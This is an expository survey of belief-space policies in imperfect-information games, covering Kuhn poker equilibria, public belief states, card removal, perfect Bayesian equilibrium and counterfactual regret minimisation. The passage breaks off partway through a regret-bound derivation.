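# Belief-space policies for games with hidden information: from counterfactual regret minimisation to DeepStack, Libratus and after

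## Poker, hidden cards and equilibrium play

A game has imperfect information when some player cannot see everything that has happened in it so far. Chess and Go are games of perfect information because both players see the whole board and are unsure only of what the other will do next. Poker players see their own cards and the betting, but not each other's cards. A good decision therefore depends on what the opponent could be holding. The opponent's bets are evidence of this, but the opponent chose them while guessing at the other player's cards in the same way. A belief-space policy is a rule for choosing actions whose input includes such beliefs, expressed as probabilities over the hidden cards.

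Poker has been a standard example since the beginnings of game theory. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it more than thirty pages of the book that founded the field. But in the 1990s Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, observed that there were very few good programs for poker or bridge, although there were many for chess, checkers and backgammon. They blamed the hidden cards, because the techniques used in games where everyone can see the position mostly fail when part of it is hidden.

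### Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn made the game small enough that he could work out every optimal way of playing it. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king, with the king highest. Each of two players puts one chip (the ante) into the pot and takes one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player then either checks (passes without betting) or bets one more chip. A player facing a bet can call (match it) or fold (give up the pot). Each hand allows only one bet, so the betting can go five ways.

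| First player | Second player | First player again | Result for the first player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| check | check | | wins 1 with the higher card, otherwise loses 1 |
| check | bet | fold | loses 1 |
| check | bet | call | wins 2 with the higher card, otherwise loses 2 |
| bet | fold | | wins 1 |
| bet | call | | wins 2 with the higher card, otherwise loses 2 |

The game is zero-sum because whatever the first player wins, the second player loses. With six possible deals, there are thirty ways for a hand to go.

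A history is the full sequence of events so far, including hidden ones. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player might be dealt the queen and the second the king, after which the first checks and the second bets. The first player must now call or fold, but cannot tell this history from the one in which the second player holds the jack. In game theory, an information set contains all the histories that a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. Kuhn poker has 24 histories at which a player must act, and they pair off into twelve information sets, six for each player. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, also finds twelve and notes that an information set matches the record of everything an agent has observed and done, a familiar concept in machine learning.

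A policy, which game theory calls a strategy, gives the probability of each action at each information set. It cannot prescribe one action against a king and another against a jack, because the player does not know which of the two the opponent holds. With two actions at each information set, six numbers describe one player's whole policy. If every number is 0 or 1, the policy is deterministic, and each player has 2⁶ = 64 such policies. A player could also pick one of the 64 at random before the deal and stick to it. Kuhn later proved that this is equivalent to randomising at each decision, provided players never forget what they have seen and done.

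### Why bluffs have to be random

A bluff is a bet with a hand that will probably lose if the opponent calls. Suppose the first player has checked and the second player holds either the king or the jack. The king can never lose, so betting it is safe. The second player has to decide whether to bluff with the jack.

If the second player never bets the jack, every bet means a king. A first player with the queen then folds to every bet and loses one chip, the same as in a showdown against the king with no bet, so betting the king gains the second player nothing against the queen. If the second player always bets the jack, a first player with the queen who sees a bet faces a king or a jack equally often. Calling breaks even on average while folding loses a chip, so the first player calls, and each called bluff loses the second player two chips, where checking would have lost one.

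Let *b* be the probability that the second player bets a jack. For a first player holding the queen and facing a bet, the chance that the other card is the jack is *b*/(1 + *b*), and the average result of calling is

$$\frac{2b - 2}{1 + b}.$$

Folding gives −1, the same as calling when *b* = 1/3. If the second player bluffs less often than that, the first player should always fold the queen; if more often, the first player should always call. But if the first player always folds, the second should always bluff, and bluffing becomes pointless if the first player always calls. Any fixed choice by one player therefore gives the other a reason to change, and this cycle stops only when the second player bluffs at random at the right rate. Koller and Pfeffer make the general point that predictable play gives away information, which an opponent can then plan around. They were surprised that none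 of the artificial-intelligence papers they cited on hidden-information games used randomised policies.

The right bluffing rate depends on the sizes of the bet and ante. Kuhn also solved the game for other sizes, and the same calculation gives the second player's bluffing rate for bets up to twice the ante. When the bet is exactly twice the ante, optimal play no longer requires bluffing. The second player can bet only with a king, and each player's expected winnings are zero. So hidden information does not always force a player to randomise, though it does in ordinary Kuhn poker.

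### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

A best response is a policy that earns as much as possible against a fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium, the concept that Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, developed for games with any number of players, is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. No player gains by changing policy alone. Ganzfried (2021), in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, lists all the equilibria of Kuhn poker. They form a single family, in which the first player may choose any number α between 0 and 1:

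| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First player opens: probability of betting | α/3 | 0 | α |
| First player has checked and faces a bet: probability of calling | 0 | (1 + α)/3 | 1 |
| Second player after a check: probability of betting | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player after a bet: probability of calling | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. None of these equilibria is deterministic, and in most of them the first player sometimes bluffs with the jack and sometimes checks the king as a trap.

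Take α = 0, so that the first player always checks. Averaging over the six deals, from jack against queen to king against queen, gives the first player

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\left(-1 - 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{4}{3} + 1\right) = -\tfrac{1}{18}$$

chips per hand. Every other α gives the same figure. Kuhn thought it plausible that the disadvantage comes from having to act first.

The first player's rate for calling with a queen changes with α. A second player holding the jack profits from bluffing unless the first player calls at least two times in three. The first player makes some of those calls with kings checked earlier and must make the rest with queens. A first player who always checks the king needs to call with only a third of the queens. One who always bets the king has no kings left in this spot and must call with two thirds of the queens. The correct play with a queen therefore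 depends on what the same player would have done with a king. Sound play has to take account of the whole range, the probability distribution over the hands a player may hold at that point.

In a two-player zero-sum game, playing an equilibrium guarantees a minimum average result. If *v* is the first player's average result when both follow the equilibrium, the second player cannot do better by deviating. Since one side's loss is the other's gain, no deviation can push the first player's average below *v*. By the same argument, the second player can guarantee an average of at least −*v*. A player who follows the equilibrium and takes each seat equally often therefore averages at least 0 against any opponent. In Kuhn poker, that player loses at most 1/18 of a chip per hand on average in one seat and wins at least 1/18 in the other. The guarantee covers only averages, so luck can still decide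 a short match. As Koller and Pfeffer stress, it holds even if the opponent knows the policy in full. This matters for programs because their code may leak and opponents can discover their habits by testing.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that *v* is the same in every equilibrium of such a game, so the two players need not agree on which equilibrium to play. This no longer holds with more players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero. Schmid illustrates the problem with two drivers at a crossroads. It is an equilibrium for either driver to stop while the other goes, but if each picks the equilibrium in which they go, they crash.

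Exploitability measures how much more a policy loses to its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium policy would lose to its own. For example, suppose the second player follows the equilibrium except in how often they bluff by betting a jack after a check.

| Jack bets after a check | First player's best response | First player's average | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| never | bet the king, fold the queen to any bet | +1/18 | 1/9 |
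| one time in three | several policies do equally well | −1/18 | 0 |
| always | check the king as a trap, call with king and queen | +1/6 | 2/9 |

A second player who never bluffs turns a winning seat into a losing one, but only against an opponent who adapts. A first player who stays with the equilibrium policy still loses 1/18 per hand, because the equilibrium calling rate makes bluffing and not bluffing equally good for a second player holding the jack. An equilibrium policy does not lose on average across both seats, but it can fail to profit from a bad habit that a human who plays regularly would notice within an hour.

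Exploitability also does not rank players by strength in the ordinary sense. Schmid observes that a strong chess program with one losing line that an opponent could find has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Researchers therefore also report match results, but these may not produce a ranking either, because player A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

### Texas hold'em

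Most of this research has centred on heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em, played with a full 52-card deck. Before the deal, one player posts a forced bet called the small blind and the other posts the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then reveals three public cards (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with more betting after each step. If neither player folds, the one with the stronger combination of private and public cards wins the pot.

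In limit hold'em every bet in a round has a fixed size, and competition rules allow at most four bets per round. In no-limit hold'em a player may bet any whole number of chips from a set minimum up to all they have left. Ganzfried notes that Libratus and DeepStack, two programs that beat professionals at the two-player no-limit game, assumed that both players start each hand with 200 big blinds.

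The freedom to choose a bet size makes no-limit poker far larger than limit poker. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, put the limit game at just under 10¹⁴ decision points, or information sets, and the no-limit game at over 10¹⁶⁰, close to their figure of about 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. Kuhn poker, by comparison, has twelve information sets. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, gives exact counts for the limit game: 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after merging hands that differ only in which suit is which. Even after that merging, a table with one byte for each available action would fill 33 terabytes, and no computer could hold such a table for no-limit.

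Johanson also counts 3.16 × 10¹⁷ game states in limit hold'em, roughly a thousand for every information set. The ratio reflects the opponent's hidden hand. In Kuhn poker, the opponent could hold either of two cards. In hold'em there are 1,326 possible private hands, and the opponent could hold any of 1,225 once a player has seen their own two cards. By the river, when all five public cards are visible, 990 remain possible.

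Researchers measure results and exploitability in hold'em in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/game or mbb/g. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game on average, half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. Much smaller margins count as decisive between serious players. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/game, which Moravčík and colleagues quote as a "huge margin of victory".

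### Learning by self-play

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward, and in self-play the program's opponent is a copy of itself, so both sides improve together. Chess and Go programs combine this with search by looking some moves ahead and using a learned estimate of how good each resulting position is for the player to move. This works because the value of a board position does not depend on how the players reached it. In poker, the value of a queen facing a bet depends on how often the opponent would have bet a jack. Poker programs that search therefore combine the visible situation with probabilities over the hidden hands, which together are called a public belief state. Self-play can also fail to reach an equilibrium. If two copies each keep switching to the best response to the other's latest policy, they can cycle forever, from never bluffing to always folding to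 always bluffing to always calling. Schmid shows that in some games even the average of all their policies is not an equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which most strong poker programs use, is a form of self-play whose average policy does approach an equilibrium.

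## How beliefs about hidden cards are represented and updated

A bet is evidence about the hand behind it. How strong the evidence is depends on how often the bettor would make the same bet with each possible hand. Suppose a player holds card *c* with probability *P*(*c*) and, when holding it, takes action *a* with probability π(*a* | *c*). Bayes' rule gives the probability of each card once the action is known:

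$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{P(c)\,\pi(a \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,\pi(a \mid c')}$$

In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player always bets the king, bets the jack one time in three and never bets the queen.

| First player's card | Probability before the betting | Probability of betting it | After a bet | After a check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | 1/3 | 1/3 | 25% | 40% |
| Queen | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
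| King | 1/3 | 1 | 75% | 0 |

### Private beliefs, ranges and public belief states

The last two columns of the table give the first player's range after each action. The range is the probability that an onlooker would assign to each hand the player might hold, if the onlooker knew the player's policy and had seen the betting but no cards.

The second player has seen one card, so they know more than the onlooker. A player's private belief is the set of probabilities they assign to the opponent's possible hands, given the betting and their own cards. If the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, they assign a 25% probability to the jack and 75% to the king. Calling is then worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1 chip, the same as folding.

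Here the private belief matches the range, but only because the first player never bets a queen. After a check, the onlooker puts 40% on the jack and 60% on the queen, while a second player holding the queen knows that the other card is the jack. In a similar case from Garrido-Merchán, the first player always checks the jack and queen and checks the king two times in three. After a check, the probabilities are 37.5% for the jack, 37.5% for the queen and 25% for the king. Garrido-Merchán describes this as the second player's belief, but it is the range. A second player holding the queen would put 60% on the jack and 40% on the king.

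A public belief state combines the public state, meaning everything that all players have seen, with the probabilities an onlooker would assign to both players' cards. It is the same for every player. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses dice to show that a public state includes more possible histories than one player's view does. Two players each roll two dice and show one of them. Each player sees three of the four dice, so only six histories are possible from that player's view, but the public state contains 36.

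A player can always get from the public belief to a private one. Let *b*(*x*, *y*) be the public probability that the first player holds *x* and the second holds *y*. As Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, write it in more general form, the second player keeps only the deals that include the card in hand and rescales them to add up to 1:

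$$b_2(x \mid y) = \frac{b(x, y)}{\sum_{x'} b(x', y)}$$

### Card removal

The formula uses a joint probability because the two hands are not independent. Both come from one deck, so a card in one hand cannot be in the other. In Kuhn poker, after the first player bets, four deals remain possible:

| First player's card | Second player's card | Probability after a bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | Queen | 1/8 |
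| Jack | King | 1/8 |
| King | Jack | 3/8 |
| King | Queen | 3/8 |

The first player's bet changes the onlooker's probabilities for the second player's card, even though the second player has not acted yet. They move from one third each to 37.5% jack, 50% queen and 12.5% king, because the bet makes it likely that the first player has the only king. Multiplying the two players' ranges as if they were independent would give about a 9% chance that both hold the jack, which is impossible because there is only one.

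A program can avoid this mistake without storing every pair of hands. The reach probability of a history is the product of one factor for chance and one for each player (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026, *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*). King against queen and jack against queen both have a chance factor of 1/6, but the first player's factor is 1 with the king and 1/3 with the jack. So the program keeps one list of factors per player, multiplies them with the chance factor when it needs a joint probability, and gives impossible deals a chance factor of zero. Card removal matters less in Texas hold'em than in a three-card game, because a player's two cards rule out only 101 of the 1,326 possible private hands.

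### Why a range needs a policy

The bluffing rate of one in three came from the equilibrium, and the second player could not observe it. A player who never bluffs would make the same bet only with a king, so nobody can infer a range from the betting alone.

A player's best policy depends on what the player believes about the other hand, and the right belief depends on the policies. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, attribute the difficulty of computing equilibria in games with hidden information to this mutual dependence, which arises whenever actions signal something about private information. A program that computes an equilibrium has to find beliefs and policies together. During a match, it usually has to assume a policy for the opponent, and the accuracy of its ranges depends on that assumption.

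### Why a position has no value of its own

Search in chess relies on every position having a value of its own. Brown and colleagues use a modified game of rock-paper-scissors to show how this fails when information is hidden. The winner takes one point from the loser, or two if either player chose scissors. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 then chooses without seeing that choice. In equilibrium, both play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and every action earns 0 on average.

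Suppose player 1 searches one step ahead, using the equilibrium value of each position that could follow. All three positions are worth 0, so playing rock every time scores as well as the correct mixture. But if player 1 does play rock every time and player 2 knows it, player 2 will answer with paper. The position after rock is then worth −1 to player 1 instead of 0, even though only the probability of reaching it has changed.

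The missing information is the whole mixture. Let player 1 choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. If player 2 knows these numbers and replies as well as possible, player 1 averages

$$V(r, p, s) = \min\,(\,p - 2s,\;\; 2s - r,\;\; 2r - 2p\,),$$

where the three terms are the results against rock, paper and scissors.

| Player 1's rock, paper, scissors | Player 2's best reply | Player 1's average |
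| --- | --- | --- |
| 100%, 0, 0 | paper | −1 |
| 50%, 50%, 0 | paper | −1/2 |
| one third each | rock | −1/3 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | any | 0 |

No mixture can do better than the one in the last row. The sum of 40% of the first term, 40% of the second and 20% of the third is always zero, so the smallest term cannot be above zero. It equals zero only when all three do, which requires *r* = *p* = 2*s*. A one-step search finds this equilibrium if it evaluates mixtures with *V*, but not if it evaluates the three positions separately.

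Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this the backward dependence problem, because the value of a decision depends on the policy that led up to it as well as on what comes next. The problem also affects teammates. In their example, one player picks a side of a coin and a partner, who cannot see the choice, tries to pick the same side. If the first player picks heads with probability *p*, the partner can succeed with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*), so the value of the partner's position cannot be determined without knowing *p*.

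### The referee game

The remedy is to make the probabilities part of the position. Brown and colleagues explain how with a simple card game in which each of two players privately receives one of 52 cards and, on each turn, folds, calls or raises. They then change the rules so that the players cannot see their own cards, but a referee can. A turn goes as follows:

1. The player whose turn it is announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each of the 52 cards. That takes 3 × 52 = 156 numbers.
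2. The referee looks at the player's real card, picks an action at random using the probabilities for that card, and carries it out in public.
3. Both players use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of each other's cards and of their own. With 52 possible cards for each player, that makes 104 numbers.
4. The other player takes a turn, knowing exactly what the first one knows.

Nobody has private information any more, so the game is now one of perfect information, like chess. Unlike in chess, a position consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, and a move consists of 156 probabilities.

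In Kuhn poker the first player would announce betting probabilities of 1/3 for the jack, 0 for the queen and 1 for the king. Suppose the referee bets. The second player then announces calling probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 1 for the same cards, and the referee calls. The call raises the probability that the second player has the king from 12.5% to 43%. Since there is only one king, it also raises the probability that the first player has the jack, from 25% to 57%, although the first player has not acted again.

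Players in the original game announce nothing, but a policy already contains a probability for every action with every possible hand, and a player just looks up the entry for the hand they hold. If everyone knows the policies, and knows that everyone knows them, they can all work out the same 104 numbers without a referee, even though the random draws stay secret. Brown and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an opponent who plays long enough will eventually work out the policy. They call the two games strategically identical, although Sokota and colleagues later showed that an equilibrium of the game with announcements may not be an equilibrium of the original.

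Written out, the update after a public action *a* by the first player is

$$b'(x, y) = \frac{b(x, y)\,\delta(a \mid x)}{\sum_{x', y'} b(x', y')\,\delta(a \mid x')},$$

where δ is the announced rule. When the dealer turns up a public card, the players instead remove every hand that contains it and rescale the rest.

A search can now stop at a public belief state and use its value. In a two-player zero-sum game, each public belief state has exactly one value for each player, the average result when both play an equilibrium from there on. A public state without the probabilities has no such value, which Brown and colleagues raise as an objection to earlier work that began subgames from public states. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a neural network trained to estimate values should take the public history and both ranges as input. If the input is only the public history, the network has to estimate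 something that is not well defined. If the input includes one player's actual card, the estimate rests on information that the opponent cannot act on.

The drawback of this representation is its size. Even this one-card game has positions with 104 continuous coordinates, and games with more hidden information can have too many to write down.

### Origins in decentralised control

Brown and colleagues credit the idea of a public belief state to research on teams whose members see different things. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) studied controllers that share a goal but have different observations, as in a communication network. They imagined a coordinator who has only the information that all the controllers share. Because a good action depends on private observations, the coordinator gives each controller a prescription,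 which is a rule that assigns an action to each possible private observation. The announcements in the referee game are also prescriptions, but they assign probabilities to actions for each possible private observation.

Their smallest example has two controllers. Each sees a shared bit and a private bit, then chooses a one-bit action. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations a controller could see, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and a direct search has to compare 256 pairs. The coordinator looks at the shared bit first, which leaves four possible prescriptions for each controller. That makes 16 pairs for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in all.

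In longer problems, the coordinator keeps a probability distribution over the hidden state of the world and everyone's private information, given the information they all share. Nayyar and colleagues proved that using this distribution to choose the best prescriptions solves the team's original problem. This turns the team's problem into one for a single decision-maker who cannot see everything, for which methods already existed. But the number of prescriptions grows quickly. Garrido-Merchán calculates that three agents with eight private observations and four actions each have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ joint prescriptions for a single step.

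According to Sokota and colleagues, other researchers independently found similar reductions at about the same time. These researchers use an occupancy state, which Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, define as the joint distribution of the hidden state, the players' private histories and the public history under a given set of policies. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two rescuers look for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The probability that the victim is on the left and both signals point left is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The two cases where the victim is on the left and the signals disagree have probability 0.08 each, and the case where the victim is on the left and both signals are wrong has probability 0.02. The four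 cases with the victim on the right mirror these. Once the rescuers fix their rules for acting, the next occupancy state is determined, because the distribution already includes all the randomness. A planner can work with occupancy states before play begins, while a public belief state also takes account of which public events have happened.

### When the reduction holds

Results for teams do not automatically carry over to opponents. Team members can agree on a deterministic prescription and lose nothing if their partners know it, whereas opponents need to randomise and have reasons to hide their intentions.

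*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012) extended the approach to games by replacing the coordinator with virtual players. Each represents a real player, sees only the common information and chooses that player's prescription. Sang and Maheshwari prove a version of this result for games without a fixed end. Every equilibrium of the original game corresponds to an equilibrium of the virtual game, and vice versa, as long as the virtual players base their choices only on the common history.

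Replacing that history with a belief also requires assuming that the common history leads to the same belief whatever strategies the players use. This can hold when the players' actions reveal nothing about their private information. It fails in poker, where a player who makes the same bet holds a king 75% of the time under one policy and every time under another. The players must therefore also know the policies, which they learn from the announcements in the referee game.

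However, announcing policies gives the players new information. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a reduction to be lossless. It must preserve the expected result of every pair of policies, have equilibria that match those of the original game, and neither add to nor take away from the players' information. Public-belief games with announced policies do not meet all three conditions. Neither do games in which a central planner chooses both players' rules based on the occupancy state, because the players cannot observe that state.

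In Escudie and colleagues' own reduction, each player plans from a set of occupancy states. The set contains every occupancy state that could result from the player's own past rules combined with any rules the opponent might have used. The two players' sets share exactly one member, the true occupancy state, but neither player needs to identify it. Escudie and colleagues prove that this reduction is lossless for every finite-horizon two-player zero-sum game of the kind they study.

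The calculations are heavy because a planner has to compare whole decision rules, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the game. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, reduce the work by having the planner choose one player's rule first and then the other's, even though the players still move at the same time. This lossless reduction cuts the computation for each update from exponential to polynomial. However, the number of probabilities in an occupancy state still grows exponentially with the length of the game, as they acknowledge in their later paper on policy iteration.

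*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) applies the same idea to games between teams. It represents each team as a single player who knows only what every member knows and issues prescriptions to the members.

### Beliefs after an action of probability zero

In another equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player always checks. If the first player bets anyway, the second player can't use Bayes' rule to infer the first player's card, because the rule requires dividing zero by zero. The equilibrium still specifies a reply, and a second player with the queen calls one time in three. That mixture makes sense only if the second player believes the probability of the jack is exactly 25%, since calling would be strictly better above that figure and folding strictly better below it, but the first player's policy doesn't imply this belief.

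The choice of belief after an event of probability zero often does not matter, because such an event adds nothing to the average result. A program that only needs the value of a pair of policies can therefore use any belief there. Sang and Maheshwari define beliefs only for histories that can occur, and Escudie and colleagues, in their policy-iteration paper, fix the others arbitrarily. For the same reason, a Nash equilibrium can include a bad reply to a bet that the equilibrium never makes, provided that the reply does not make the bet profitable. These bad replies are a weakness against people, who do make such bets.

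Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a stricter standard that also covers such surprises. It specifies a belief at every information set along with the policies. Konicki and colleagues use a definition by the economist Giacomo Bonanno, which has three requirements:

- At every information set, including those that should never occur, no player can do better by changing policy, given the belief there.
- Wherever play can arrive with positive probability, the beliefs follow Bayes' rule.
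- A single ranking of all histories by plausibility must fit both the policies and the beliefs. An action that the policy sometimes takes leaves a history as plausible as before, and an action that it never takes makes it less plausible. At each information set, the belief gives positive probability to the most plausible histories and none to the rest.

The ranking prevents players from explaining one unexpected action by assuming another. In a three-player example from Konicki and colleagues, the first player's policy excludes a certain action, and the second player's policy prescribes a particular response to it. If the first player takes the action anyway, the third player, who cannot see the second player's response, must assume that the second player followed the policy.

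To compute such equilibria, Konicki and colleagues adapted counterfactual regret minimisation. The standard method weights each information set by how likely the opponent and chance are to lead there, so sets that the opponent never lets play reach have no influence. Their version, PBE-CFR, evaluates each information set as if play had already reached it, using the current belief about which history occurred. After every iteration it recomputes the beliefs, using Bayes' rule where it can and otherwise dividing the probability equally among the most plausible histories.

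The equal division is a convenience that Bonanno's definition does not require, and it can rule out an equilibrium. In the Kuhn poker equilibrium where the first player never opens with a bet, it would give a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet a belief of 50% jack and 50% king. Calling would then be worth 0 and folding −1, so this player would always call, and the first player could exploit this by betting with the king. The equilibrium therefore does not meet Bonanno's definition with equal shares, but it does with a belief of 25% jack and 75% king.

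Konicki and colleagues prove that PBE-CFR converges in two-player zero-sum games. They also tested it on about 2,000 non-zero-sum games based on Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and measured the most a player could gain by changing one action at any information set. After 5,000 rounds of learning, this gain averaged 0.0073 points in the smaller version and 0.0096 in the larger, where payoffs are around 10 points. PBE-CFR usually took longer than the standard method, but less than ten times as long. They leave poker for future work.

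## Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) handles the mutual dependence of policies and beliefs iteratively. It starts from arbitrary policies, usually ones that give every action equal probability. At each iteration, it works out how each player could have done better against the other and shifts both policies in that direction. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method and used it on a poker game with more than 10¹² states, whereas the best earlier methods could handle about 10¹⁰.

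### Regret matching

Suppose a player faces the same decision at every iteration while the opponent's policy keeps changing. The regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by taking that action every time than by following the policies actually used. Regret matching plays each action in proportion to its regret *R* so far and ignores negative regrets:

$$\pi^{T+1}(a) = \frac{R_+^T(a)}{\sum_{a'} R_+^T(a')}, \qquad R_+ = \max(R, 0)$$

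With regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the player chooses the first action 75% of the time and the second 25%. If no regret is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability. Schmid notes that no deterministic rule, including taking the action with the highest regret, can guarantee that average regret goes to zero. An opponent who can predict the player's choice can make it wrong every time.

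A short proof bounds the regret of regret matching. Each iteration adds a new regret *r*(*a*) for each action, measured against the policy's expected payoff, so the sum of π(*a*)*r*(*a*) is zero. The probabilities π(*a*) are proportional to the accumulated positive regrets *R*₊(*a*), so the sum of *R*₊(*a*)*r*(*a*) is zero too. The vector of new regrets is therefore at right angles to *R*₊, and by Pythagoras the squared length of *R*₊ grows by at most |*A*|Δ² per iteration, where |*A*| is the number of actions and Δ is the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs. After *T* iterations, no accumulated regret can exceed Δ√(|*A*|*T*), so the average regret per iteration falls at least as fast as 1/√*T*, whatever the opponent does.

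### Counterfactual value

A poker hand involves several linked decisions. Zinkevich and colleagues ran regret matching separately at every information set, rather than treating each complete deterministic policy as a single action. Kuhn poker has only 64 such policies per player, but Leduc hold'em, a test game with six cards and 288 information sets, has more than 10⁸⁶ in all.

For this they needed a local payoff whose regrets add up to a limit on regret in the whole game. They used the counterfactual value. For player *i* taking action *a* at information set *I*, it is

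$$v_i(I, a) = \sum_{h \in I} p_{-i}(h)\, u_i(h, a).$$

Here *u*ᵢ(*h*, *a*) is the player's expected payoff if play reaches history *h*, the player takes *a*, and everyone follows the current policies afterwards. The weight *p*₋ᵢ(*h*) is the reach probability of *h* with only the factors from chance and the opponent included. The value of the information set, *v*ᵢ(*I*), is the average of *v*ᵢ(*I*, *a*) over actions, weighted by the player's current policy. Each iteration adds *v*ᵢ(*I*, *a*) − *v*ᵢ(*I*) to the regret for action *a*.

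Leaving out the player's own factor lets the program learn about situations that the player currently avoids. If the first player in Kuhn poker always bets the queen, they never face a bet after checking it. The program still has to estimate how well they would do there in order to evaluate checking.

One iteration then goes as follows:

1. Starting from the deal, multiply action probabilities along each line of play to get the reach probabilities.
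2. Starting from the final payoffs, work back up and compute the counterfactual value of every action.
3. At each information set, add the new regrets to the stored totals.
4. Use regret matching to set the next policy, and add the current policy to a running average.

The program stores two numbers for each action at each information set, a total regret and a total for the average policy.

### One update in Kuhn poker

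Let both players start with uniform play, and consider a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet.

| First player's card | Chance of the deal | First player's probability of betting | Weight | Result of calling | Result of folding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 | +2 | −1 |
| King | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 | −2 | −1 |

Calling has a counterfactual value of 2/12 − 2/12 = 0, and folding has −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6. The current policy chooses each half the time, so its value is −1/12. The regret is therefore +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. Only calling has positive regret, so the next policy always calls.

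The weights in this calculation are unnormalised beliefs. Dividing each by their sum, 1/6, gives a probability of 50% for the jack and 50% for the king, which matches Bayes' rule for an opponent who bets half the time with either card. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, describe the normalised weights as the player's belief about which history has occurred. CFR uses such beliefs at every information set, but it recomputes the weights from the current policies at each iteration rather than storing them.

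Without rescaling, the weights are all zero at an information set that the opponent's strategy prevents play from reaching, a problem that PBE-CFR addresses.

Two more iterations show the implied belief moving as the first player's policy changes:

| Iteration | First player bets the jack | bets the queen | bets the king | Implied probability of a jack, for a second player with the queen facing a bet |
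| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 |

After uniform play, betting looks better than checking for the first player, whichever card they hold, because the second player folds too often. By the second iteration the second player calls with the queen and king, so the first player's regret for checking rises. In all three iterations the probability that the first player holds a jack is above 25%, where calling and folding are equally good, so the second player keeps calling with the queen.

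### Why the answer is the average policy

The policy in the second iteration bets every card. A best response to it wins a third of a chip per hand, six times what an equilibrium policy would lose. Later policies can keep swinging in this way however long the program runs, but the average policy over all iterations approaches an equilibrium.

The average has to weight each iteration by the player's own probability *p*ᵢ of playing to reach the information set:

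$$\bar\pi_i^T(a \mid I) = \frac{\sum_{t} p_i^t(I)\, \pi_i^t(a \mid I)}{\sum_{t} p_i^t(I)}$$

Suppose the first player has checked the queen and faces a bet. The first iteration's policy checks the queen half the time and then calls half the time. The second iteration's policy would always call, but it never checks the queen. The correct average after two iterations is to call half the time, not three quarters of the time, because a player who picked one of the two policies at random before the hand could reach this decision only by picking the first.

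If both players have low regret, their average policies are hard to exploit. To see why, let *w* be the first player's average result over all iterations, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the players' average regrets.

- No fixed policy would have earned the first player more than *w* + ε₁ against the second player's sequence of policies. Facing the second player's average policy gives the same expected result as facing the sequence, so a best response to that average earns at most *w* + ε₁.
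- By the same reasoning, a best response to the first player's average policy cannot push the first player below *w* − ε₂.
- The equilibrium value *v* cannot exceed *w* + ε₁, because the second player's average policy holds every opponent to that amount.

The first player's average policy thus guarantees at least *v* − ε₁ − ε₂, so its exploitability is at most ε₁ + ε₂. By symmetry, the same exploitability bound holds for the second player's average policy.

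### The bound on average regret

It remains to connect the regrets at single information sets to regret in the whole game. Suppose player *i* had used some other policy π′ throughout. The total gain would have been

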